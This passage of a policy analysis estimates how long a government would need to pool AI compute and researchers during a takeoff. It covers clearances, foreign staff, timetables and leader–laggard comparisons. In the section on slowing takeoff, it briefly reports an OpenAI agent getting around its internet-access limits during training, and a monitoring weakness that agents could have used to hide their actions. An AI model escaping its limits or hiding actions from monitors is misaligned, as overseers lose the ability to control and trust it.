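The decision takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would speed up less than half of the process. Shorter official figures often cover only part of the process. The government's Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 57 days for Top Secret cases in the previous quarter, but that covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not accurately recorded how long clearances took.

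In an emergency, researchers would probably start on temporary clearances. A temporary Secret clearance took about seven days on average to get in 2022, according to *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*. It can last up to a year without special approval, as *Interim Security Clearance* explains, but it doesn't give access to some information, including nuclear weapons data and cryptographic material.

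Government workers already commonly start before their vetting is finished. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of workers being vetted don't have to wait for a final decision, though that figure includes many less sensitive jobs and only about half of agencies supplied data. It also reports a backlog of more than 152,000 investigations. Four thousand AI researchers would add less than 3 percent to that backlog, so officials could put them at the front of the queue without delaying anyone else much.

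The Manhattan Project also let scientists start work before their paperwork was complete. J. Robert Oppenheimer had been directing the Los Alamos laboratory for months when General Leslie Groves ordered his clearance in July 1943, over the objections of security officers. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen, and the United States was at war with Italy, when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. He became an American citizen in July 1944.

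The Americans saved time by accepting British scientists on Britain's word, but one of them, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A spy in a joint AI project might be able to copy its best model in minutes.

### Foreign researchers

Foreign citizens normally can't get an American security clearance, however long they wait. Officials can give people with rare skills limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret information. If officials let only cleared citizens work with pooled weights, they could lose a large part of the research staff on the first day.

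Nobody has published the share of foreign citizens among researchers at the leading laboratories, but two studies measure how many AI researchers in the United States have Chinese degrees. In 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study described in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Some of them will have become American citizens since then. A newer study by Carnegie China, reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), found that the share of researchers in the United States with Chinese degrees had risen by four percentage points, even as more of China's graduates stayed at home.

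Visa figures are a closer measure of citizenship. Students on temporary visas earned 59 percent of American doctorates in computer science, according to Brookings. All 11 researchers Meta named in June 2025 were immigrants, seven of them originally from China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). A citizens-only rule could plausibly exclude a third or more of a joint project's researchers, though the true share could be much higher or lower.

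The government imposed such a rule on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including its own foreign employees. Many of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which customers were American, so it disabled both models for all of them. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days (Fortune, 2026).

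If many of a joint project's researchers lost access to its best models for 18 days, the interruption would take up about 15 percent of the four months left in the shorter hypothetical takeoff. The June order came from a concern about a security flaw in one product. Officials worried about spies in a national project would have a stronger reason to keep the rule in place.

Their worry would have some basis. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon says he is 90 percent sure that Chinese spies already work at both OpenAI and Anthropic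 (NDTV, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*), but he offered no public proof.

Open access helps spies, but it also helps colleagues learn from one another's experiments. A government could keep more of that benefit by vetting individuals and restricting only the most sensitive files. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues for risk-based vetting so that American laboratories can keep recruiting from abroad. The simplest version for a joint project would let existing staff keep working on what they already know while investigators checked them, but would restrict their access to other companies' weights.

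Most foreign researchers may be willing to stay under those terms. Of 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, despite the pandemic and tighter visa rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But none of them had experienced a government takeover of their laboratory. jhallard expects a government to also use visas as leverage, by speeding up renewals for people at cooperative companies, and warns that threatening researchers' right to work could do more damage than seizing equipment.

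### Fewer people to move as AI takes over the research

The strongest reply to jhallard's argument comes from the same essay, which credits it to Herbie Bradley. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it were instead run by 15 executives overseeing automated research, it would be much more like a defense contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. jhallard therefore thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that the government waits until the researchers have lost their leverage.

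Automation would also make knowledge easier to transfer between laboratories. When AI systems run the experiments, much of what they learn ends up in code, logs and instructions, which a joint project can copy almost as easily as weights. The project still has to work out which results apply to another laboratory's models, but automated researchers could read the records far faster than human researchers could learn from new colleagues.

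Waiting would therefore shorten this part of pooling time, though it would not necessarily bring the end of pooling any closer. Suppose that combining the researchers would take eight months today, and that this falls steadily to zero over the next 12 months as AI takes over their work. A government that starts s months from now finishes in month t, when

t − s = 8 × (1 − t/12)

If work on combining the model weights and researchers starts at once, it finishes after 4.8 months, because the amount of work shrinks while it is under way. If it starts six months later, it takes only 2.4 months but finishes in month 8.4, which is 3.6 months later. Waiting would be worthwhile only if starting early drove away enough people to cause a longer delay than that.

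Both takeoff scenarios start with research already automated, so a government would have far fewer people to combine than Google or Meta did. But in late 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and a government that tried to pool laboratories then would still have needed most of their researchers.

The number of essential people may not fall to zero, either. jhallard suggests that the last 50 people in the building might be the ones nobody can replace. A government could give 50 people security clearances in a week or two and pay them almost anything, but any one of them could then hold up the whole project by leaving.

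## Whether the leader can pool in time to benefit

An unprepared government whose AI companies resisted would need a little over a year to pool the country's compute. If the companies cooperated, it would need about eight months, and if it had also prepared, about three and a half months. These totals assume that steps overlap where possible and otherwise run one after another.

### Three timetables

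All figures are in months, counted from the first signal that pooling is needed. An asterisk marks a figure based on judgement rather than a measured case.

| Step | Unprepared, contested | Unprepared, cooperative | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 3 | 0.5* |
| Deciding | 2.5 | 1* | 0.5* |
| Ordering or negotiating | 1* | 1* | 0.5* |
| Transferring | 4 | 2 | 1* |
| Integrating, after the transfer | 3* | 1* | 1* |
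| Total | 13.5 | 8 | 3.5 |

The measured figures all come from 2026: METR took 12 weeks to study Anthropic's speed-up, 75 days passed between the Hugging Face disclosure and the accord, and SpaceX's leases allowed roughly two months to reach full capacity for Anthropic and roughly four for Google. SpaceX agreed to both leases, so a company that resists may take longer than four months.

Integration overlaps with the transfer, so the table includes only the integration time remaining after the transfer. In the contested case, this is three months, because the companies' engineers would help late or not at all. All three figures are well below the seven months or more that Google and Meta needed, because AI would already be doing most of the research.

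The timetables rest on two assumptions that could easily fail. The contested one assumes that no judge blocks the order, and all three assume that researchers start work on temporary clearances. If officials in the cooperative case insisted on full Top Secret clearances and applied for them on the day they decided to pool, the average wait of 243 days would push the finish from month 8 to month 12.

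Suppose the first signal arrives on the first day of takeoff. In a six-month takeoff, only the prepared government finishes pooling in time, with two and a half months left to use the pool. In a one-year takeoff, the government has four months left in the cooperative case but finishes six weeks too late in the contested one. In a three-year takeoff, it has at least 22 months left in every case. Lifland puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at 30 percent, so an unprepared government facing resistance would have at least a 30 percent chance of finishing too late.

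A late signal makes it much harder to pool in time. If the signal comes four months into takeoff, even the prepared government finishes pooling after a six-month takeoff has ended, and the government in the cooperative case finishes on the last day of a one-year takeoff.

### How much compute pooling would add

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that the four- or fivefold gain in compute from consolidation would bring scaling forward by about a year. This is consistent with the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which had been roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a 4.5-fold increase takes 13 months. Their better-known figure of two years is for a project that also spends as large a share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year.

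The estimate assumes that the project devotes the same fraction of its compute to its largest training run as before. It also assumes ample political support, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the difficulty of getting the chips. The year is therefore the gain from a finished pool, before subtracting the time and disruption involved in creating it.

Newer figures allow a rough check. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American laboratories were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's total.

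The multiple depends on which project receives the chips. If Anthropic received them, its compute would grow about fivefold. The estimates are also uncertain. If Google DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of its range, pooling all five would multiply the largest project's compute by only 2.8.

A government could also take chips that no leading laboratory uses. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If 72 percent of the world's working AI compute was in the United States, OpenAI's share of the American total was about 14 to 21 percent (or 12 percent of the larger American stock of March 2026). Pooling everything in the country would multiply OpenAI's compute by five to seven. But many of the extra chips run recommendation systems and other companies' products, and a government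 would struggle to collect them all.

Berg and Ho's multiple lies between the two results, so it still looks reasonable for a pool that includes the five laboratories and some of the cloud companies' other chips.

A laboratory can also get more research compute without pooling. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so it could nearly double its research compute by cutting off its customers. It would lose most of its revenue, but a company that expected superintelligence within a year might accept that. But Epoch AI notes that cloud companies operate some of the chips that run a laboratory's models, as part of their own services, and the laboratory may not be able to redirect those chips to research.

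### When pooling pays for its own disruption

Pooling takes engineers away from research while they move work between sites and adapt code. Suppose this disrupts the leading project for D months, during which it progresses at a fraction φ of its normal pace. Afterwards it progresses g times as fast as it would have done without the extra chips. If T months of takeoff remain when the disruption starts, the project gets through

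φD + g(T − D)

months' worth of normal progress. Without pooling it would get through T. Pooling therefore pays only if φD + g(T − D) is greater than T, which rearranges to

T > D(g − φ) ÷ (g − 1)

Having 4.5 times the compute would make research less than 4.5 times as fast, because researchers would run the most promising experiments first and get less from each additional one. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.4, the speedup g is 4.5^0.4, or about 1.8. If pooling then disrupts research for three months, during which it continues at half its original speed, pooling increases total research progress only if more than 4.8 months of takeoff remain. If research stops completely during those three months, more than 6.6 months must remain.

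The exponent of 0.4 is an assumption, and the true value might change as AI takes over more of the research. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent, again for a three-month disruption. The highest exponent in the table, 0.65, is the one used earlier to illustrate Kwa's model.

| Exponent | Speed-up from 4.5 times the compute | Months needed if research runs at half pace | Months needed if research stops |
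|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.65 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

In the three timetables, the leading project keeps working normally until the transfer starts. The disruption then lasts seven months in the contested case, three in the cooperative case and two in the prepared case. With an exponent of 0.4 and research at half pace during the disruption, the leading project would reach superintelligence after roughly this many months:

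| Without pooling | Unprepared, contested | Unprepared, cooperative | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (the transfer has not started) | 7 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 14.6 | 11 | 8.7 |
| 36 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 |

In a one-year takeoff, a contested attempt at pooling delays the leader by more than two months compared with not pooling. A cooperative attempt gains only a month, which a slightly longer disruption would wipe out. In a three-year takeoff, even a contested attempt brings superintelligence forward by eight months. Preparation saves about six months compared with a contested attempt in both takeoffs, but only in the one-year takeoff does it determine whether pooling is worth trying.

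A government could reduce the disruption by taking chips from the companies that are behind and having a separate group of engineers set them up, leaving the leading project's researchers to their work. If the project kept working at 90 percent of its normal pace during a three-month disruption, pooling would be worthwhile with as little as 3.4 months left, instead of 4.8. The project would go without the other companies' staff and most of their discoveries, at least at first. But staff take longer to combine than any other part of a laboratory, so in a short takeoff it makes sense to start with the chips.

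Pooling fewer laboratories could also help. Combining only OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute would give OpenAI 1.9 times as much and speed up its research by about 30 percent, a little less than half of the roughly 65 percent gain from combining all five. Pooling all five would slow research to half pace for three months, so it would be worthwhile only with more than 5.3 months left. If pooling two caused only one month of this disruption, the threshold would fall to 2.7 months. A government with little time could start with two and add the others later.

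### The calendar in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, gives dates for both takeoff and pooling in a single timeline. It is a scenario, so its dates are not evidence of how long either would take. The writers thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster.

In the story excerpt that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and builds superintelligence in December. The president received a memo in February that listed nationalisation as an option, but his advisers persuaded him that nationalisation would ruin a successful industry. Officials don't draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to give other companies' data centers to OpenBrain until August, five months into takeoff. The plan would raise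 OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

China starts much earlier, bringing its AI companies together from mid-2026. By August 2027, one of them uses almost all of the country's compute. But China has only 10 percent of the world's compute, so even a nearly complete pool gives it half as much as OpenBrain.

On the cooperative timetable, pooling takes four months after a government decides to do it, so a decision in August would produce a working pool in December, just as takeoff ended. The plan would multiply OpenBrain's compute by only 2.5, which speeds up research by about 1.4 times if the exponent is 0.4. If pooling slowed research to half pace for three months, there would need to be at least 6.4 months of takeoff left to make up for the lost progress. Acting on the February memo would have left ten months.

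OpenBrain probably uses a larger share of the world's compute than any real AI laboratory did in 2025. The scenario gives it 2.5 million H100 equivalents late that year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI. A real government might therefore have more to gain from pooling than the one in the story.

The government does carry out a version of its plan in one of the story's two endings. OpenBrain slows down after finding signs that its AI is working against it, and its Chinese rival narrows the gap. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their chief executives accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the new leadership. According to a note to the August plan, resistance from them would make it a "huge political and legal nightmare".

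In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches 50 percent of the world's compute through this deal. The United States has another 20 percent, but it is scattered among small clusters, needed for critical services or hard to secure. The consolidation appears to finish within the month, faster than either of SpaceX's leases. The story doesn't describe the engineering involved.

Automated engineers could explain the speed. Earlier in the story, AI agents need only a month or two to get China's mixed collection of chips working almost as efficiently as American ones. If real agents could do the same, integration would take less time as takeoff went on, and the timetables here would be too long for the technical work. The agents would do much less to shorten a court case or a negotiation between chief executives.

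### Preparing or pooling before takeoff

A government can start pooling compute before takeoff begins. To have a pool ready on the first day, it would need to start three and a half months ahead if it were prepared, and thirteen and a half months ahead if it were unprepared and the companies resisted. In the second case, a government expecting takeoff at the end of 2027 would have had to start in mid-November 2026. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development shortly before then, and METR's evidence did not show whether the speed-up would sustain itself.

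If the warning is false, preparing to pool is less risky than pooling. The Institute for Progress recommends policies that would be useful even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Its proposals were for controlling the pace of AI research, but the same test works for pooling. Resident evaluators, better security and software that runs on several kinds of chips would be useful even without a takeoff. A full merger could needlessly leave the country with one AI company and no competition.

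Preparation is easier because a few companies own most of the compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of it is abroad, but contracts with these five companies would cover a large part of the American supply. The government could also take stakes in major AI companies. Senior officials have reportedly discussed this, and Sam Altman has floated the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving the government shares, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Shares might give officials earlier information about takeoff, but a minority stake wouldn't let them decide what a company runs on its chips.

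Some of the pooling may happen without the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. A government that waited would then have fewer companies to combine, but it would gain less by combining them. If the largest project already had half of national compute, pooling could at most double that project's compute.

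New chips could also join a prepared pool in less than the usual three months. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery. By late that year, installation took weeks.

### Slowing takeoff down

A government could instead order AI companies to slow down while it pooled their compute. Events in 2026 suggest that companies can stop training quickly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and the company stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security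 overhaul* (2026).

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

A company that wants to stop can therefore do so within days, while pooling takes months. But both companies paused voluntarily and decided when to resume, and none of the pauses bound any other company in the United States or China. The pauses were also much shorter than the two to seven months of disruption in the three timetables.

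Officials might find it harder to confirm that a company has paused its automated research than to order the pause. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research reported in October that OpenAI's internal systems had a weakness that the company's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. A government that relied on a pause would need evidence that automated researchers weren't still working somewhere in a company's data centers.

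Even a perfectly enforced pause wouldn't help the leader reach superintelligence sooner. A project that stops work to pool has a φ of zero, so in the main example it needs 6.6 months of takeoff remaining to benefit, instead of 4.8. The pause gives officials more calendar time, but the research still has to be done afterwards. Stopping earlier, while officials are still deciding, adds delay without making the pool larger.

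Pausing or slowing AI development gives rivals abroad time to catch up. In *AI 2027*, China's best project is two months behind OpenBrain in August. Transfer and integration take two months in the prepared timetable, so pausing for them would use up the whole lead. If OpenBrain kept developing at half pace instead, it would lose one month. Under the contested timetable, it would lose three and a half months even at half pace, and the Chinese project would move ahead before the American pool was ready. A government might still choose to pause because it feared losing control of its AI, but to stay ahead it would need a larger lead or a rival that also slowed down.

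The AI Futures Project now proposes that the United States and China agree to a verifiable slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen, one of the plan's six writers, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Any of the three timetables would fit easily into a decade.

But the plan would spread AI development across several companies and countries and have companies share everything except their model weights. A government that brought all its compute into one project would be working against the plan, and the other government might see the pooling as preparation to break the agreement. The two governments would also have to negotiate the deal and agree on how to check compliance. The plan could therefore lengthen a short takeoff only if they had done most of that work before takeoff began.

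## Whether slow takeoff helps a laggard that centralizes

A laggard with a fifth of the leader's compute can match the leader's largest project by pooling all its compute, as long as the leader's compute stays divided among separate projects. A longer takeoff gives the leader time to pool too, so a laggard may do better if takeoff lasts a little over a year than if it lasts three.

### Where the argument comes from

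The argument that slow takeoff helps a laggard that centralizes has four premises: (1) in a slow takeoff, a state that starts behind can still compete months or years later; (2) its best project would progress faster with more compute; (3) it can pool its compute before the leader does; and (4) enough of takeoff then remains for the larger project to narrow the gap.

Most of the older debate is about the first premise. Bostrom called a lead big enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. A fast takeoff would probably give the front-runner this advantage, because nobody else would be close. According to a blog's summary of his fifth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), he thought a slower takeoff could too, since progress speeds up after the crossover.

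In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the chapter that she led, Katja Grace pointed out that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. Other projects are therefore probably improving at a similar pace then. After the crossover, the leader's own AI produces most of the leader's improvement, and a laggard can no longer count on the same help.

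In the same discussion, Christiano saw little reason to consider AI exceptional unless its abilities changed very quickly. He argued that if a team with a billion dollars became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. In his later essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that a slightly weaker AI would bring military capabilities almost as great as those of the most advanced one. On that view, a state only a little behind remains hard to dominate.

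Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of the future but disagreed with people who found it reassuring. He argued that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as those 30 years. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

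The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in *Situational Awareness*, that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years decided the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war.

Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. For example, a project that is 90 ideas behind its rival and finds 30 a year needs three years to catch up. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, it can close the same gap in less than four months.

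He compares the two projects to cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research does for AI projects, the time gap shrinks dramatically.

This correction supports the laggard's first premise, but only while research is public. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in takeoff and keep their discoveries to themselves, and a leading country that pooled its laboratories under government control would have even more reason to do so. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough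 ahead to win a war easily. They still disagreed, mostly about whether a company could do it.

These writers say little about a state that combines its own projects. Aschenbrenner comes closer, arguing that China has a clear path to competing once its government recognizes what AI could do. The remaining premises depend on how much compute each side has and how quickly it can pool it.

### Comparing the largest projects

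The size of a country's largest project is its national compute multiplied by the largest project's share. The comparison between leader and laggard is therefore

leader's largest project ÷ laggard's largest project = (leader's national compute ÷ laggard's national compute) × (leader's largest share ÷ laggard's largest share)

Suppose the leader has 75 units of compute and the laggard has 15, with 20 percent of each in the country's largest project. The leader's largest project then has 15 units and the laggard's has 3, a ratio of 5 to 1. If only the laggard pools, its project grows to 15 units, matching the leader's. If the leader pools too, the ratio returns to 5 to 1.

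In this example, even if the laggard pools all its compute, the leader stays ahead as long as its largest project has more than 20 percent of its own compute. The leader doesn't have to pool everything, since combining two projects of 15 units each would put it ahead by 2 to 1.

The real totals are similarly lopsided. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. The Epoch AI figures used earlier give the United States about 72 percent, or 14.5 million H100 equivalents, at the end of March 2026. That leaves about 5.7 million for all other countries combined, so China had at most that many.

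China's total is much less certain. Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters put China's share of the world's computing performance at about 15 percent in May 2025, but the count covered only a minority of the world's chips. If China had the same share in March 2026, it would have had about 3 million H100 equivalents, and the United States would have had 4.8 times as much. Even if China had all the compute outside the United States, the United States would have had 2.6 times as much.

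The location of compute is also an imperfect guide to which state can direct it. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and some of that is abroad. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, where Beijing would find it harder to commandeer them.

If the largest American project has OpenAI's end-2025 share of 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute, and the largest Chinese project has 20 percent of China's, the formula gives these results:

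| Who pools | Worked example | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 to 1 | Between 3.3 and 5 to 1 |
| Only the laggard | 1 to 1 | Between 0.7 and 1 to 1 |
| Only the leader | 25 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Both | 5 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |

A complete Chinese pool would therefore have at least as much compute as OpenAI, and perhaps 50 percent more. If China had only 10 percent of the world's compute, as in *AI 2027*, a complete pool would have at least two-thirds as much as OpenAI and at most the same amount.

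The United States could respond without a national project by merging only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Together they had 1.9 times OpenAI's compute, which would be 19 to 29 percent of the world's total. That would keep the merged project ahead of all the compute in China.

The argument doesn't apply to other countries. If the European Union pooled every chip on its territory, it would have less than half as much compute as OpenAI. A coalition of all the countries outside the United States would have enough, but Kokotajlo expected coalitions to struggle with AI research, which depends on talented people talking face to face.

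### Which side pools first

If both sides start pooling compute at the same time and the laggard pools faster, the effect depends on when takeoff ends. If it ends before either side has finished pooling, the projects that already existed determine the outcome. If it ends after the laggard has finished but before the leader has, the laggard gains. If it ends after both have finished, each country's total compute determines the outcome, unless the leader has chosen to stay divided.

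The laggard gets no such opening if the leader is faster. In the middle case, the leader has its whole national stock in use while the laggard still has one ordinary project. The table uses the example of 75 units against 15:

| When takeoff ends | Laggard pools faster | Leader pools faster |
|---|---|---|
| Before either side finishes | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| After the faster side finishes | 1 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
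| After both sides finish | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The laggard's opening lasts only for the difference between the two pooling times. For example, a laggard might need six months to pool its compute. An unprepared leader whose companies resist needs 13.5 months, so the laggard has an opening of 7.5 months, however long takeoff lasts. A prepared leader needs only 3.5 months, so the laggard has no opening.

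If one side starts pooling earlier, the date each side finishes matters rather than how long each takes. A state that pools slowly can finish first if it starts a year ahead, and a laggard has more reason to start early because its position is worse if nobody pools.

### How much ground the laggard could make up

Equal compute doesn't let a laggard catch up. Two projects that progress at the same speed stay the same number of months apart, like Kokotajlo's cars. To close the gap, the laggard has to progress faster than the leader:

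months needed to catch up = months behind ÷ (laggard's speed relative to the leader − 1)

A complete Chinese pool with one and a half times OpenAI's compute would progress about 1.18 times as fast as OpenAI, if research speed is again proportional to compute raised to the power 0.4. At that rate, it would need 34 months to close a six-month gap. An exponent of 0.65 would shorten that to 20 months, which is still a long time to rely on the leading country's compute staying divided.

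Until the laggard's pool is ready, its best project has 3 percent of the world's compute and OpenAI has 10 percent, so the laggard progresses about 0.62 times as fast as OpenAI. Over six months of pooling, it would fall another 2.3 months behind.

The result then depends on how the leader responds. In the table, the leader either stays divided or follows the contested timetable, in which its research runs at half pace for the last seven months of pooling. After pooling, the leader has 4.5 times the compute it started with. The figures show the change in the laggard's position since the start, in months of the leader's normal progress.

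| Months since both sides started | Leader stays divided | Leader pools against resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 lost | 2.3 lost |
| 11 | 1.4 lost | 0.8 gained |
| 13.5 | 1.0 lost | 2.5 gained |
| 18 | 0.2 lost | 0.4 lost |
| 24 | 0.9 gained | 4.3 lost |
| 30 | 1.9 gained | 8.2 lost |

A laggard that started two months behind would briefly overtake a leader that pooled badly, but one that started six months behind would not overtake the leader in either column. If the leader stays divided, a longer takeoff keeps helping the laggard, but after 30 months the laggard has gained less than two months.

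The laggard's best result is 2.5 months, and this barely changes with the exponent. An exponent of 0.2 gives 2.9 months and one of 0.65 gives 2.5. Most of that result comes from the leader's own disruption, which sets the leader back by three and a half months of progress. A leader that sees a rival pooling compute could therefore make things worse by rushing into a hostile merger of its own laboratories, if takeoff ends soon afterwards.

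These calculations favour the laggard by using the low estimate for OpenAI, assuming that China can pool every chip it has, and leaving out any disruption to the laggard's research. But they also leave out copying. A laggard that learns from published research, or steals the leader's weights, could catch up much faster than its own compute would allow.

But spies don't always close the gap quickly. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy, and that leaks would not increase as fast as research sped up.

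### Equal compute and equal ability

A count of H100 equivalents leaves out how well a project uses its chips. Algorithmic efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, so a laggard whose algorithms are six months behind the leader's would need about 1.7 times the leader's compute to match its effective compute. The most favourable estimate for a complete Chinese pool is only 1.5 times OpenAI's compute.

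A laggard's pool will also probably mix more kinds of chips, because the laggard has to use whatever it could buy or make. If its engineers got 30 percent of the chips' theoretical performance and the leader's engineers got 40 percent, the laggard would lose another quarter of its effective compute.

But less compute doesn't always mean a weaker model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this through efficiency while American export controls limited its access to chips. Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, discusses the case in an online article, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, and warns that matching a model is easier than matching the infrastructure needed to use it widely. That infrastructure matters a great deal in a takeoff, because a laggard with an equally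 good automated researcher could still run only as many copies as its chips allowed.

The balance of talent could shift in either direction. Automated research helps a laggard that has plenty of chips but few experts, but the laggard gets this help later than the leader because its own AI must first become good enough to do the research. The leader could also lose researchers if a citizens-only rule shut them out and they took their experience to the laggard.

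### Why the leader might stay divided

A leader may think that competition between laboratories is worth more than a larger project, because five laboratories can try five approaches and the country needs only one to work. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a crucial improvement within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67 percent. A merged laboratory with a single research plan would need more than three times the chance of one separate laboratory to do as well.

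Real laboratories are less independent than this. They hire one another's staff, read the same papers and often try the same things. A well-run pool could also give separate teams their own compute and let them try different approaches. Competition is most valuable when nobody knows which approach will work, and less valuable when everyone knows what to do but lacks the chips to do it. When chips are what's lacking, a laggard's pool would work best, but staying divided would also hurt the leader more.

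The formula leaves out this benefit because it compares only the largest projects. A laggard could match the biggest American project and still lose to the second or third biggest if one of them had a better idea.

### More chips for both sides

The leader can also use a long takeoff to build more compute. If both countries' compute stocks grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If the leader's grows 2.5-fold a year and the laggard's twofold, a ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 7.8 to 1 after two years. The leader could then match all of the laggard's pooled compute with a project that had 13 percent of the leader's total.

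New construction helps only in the longer takeoffs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes 24 months on average from approval to its first working chips. At that pace, a project approved on the first day of an 11-month takeoff would have no working chips before the takeoff ended, while in a 30-month takeoff it would have them for the last six months. In a short takeoff, both sides depend on data centers that are already open or under construction.

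The leader would not necessarily build faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead fragile because limited grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition are slowing construction while China mobilizes to close the gap. Export controls can limit the laggard's supply of chips, but they don't speed up power connections in the leader's country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a coalition in which democracies share sites, energy and supply chains. Adding the European Union's present compute would raise the leader's 75 units to at most 80, so the coalition's main benefit would be room for future data centers.

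### RAND's simulations of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), the full RAND report, tests whether an early lead in AI tends to fade or grow. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps in their AI technology, how widely they use AI, and their hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the technology. The extra income can then pay for more hardware.

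The technology gap changes according to

growth of the technology gap = initial advantage + λ × technology gap + β × gap in AI use

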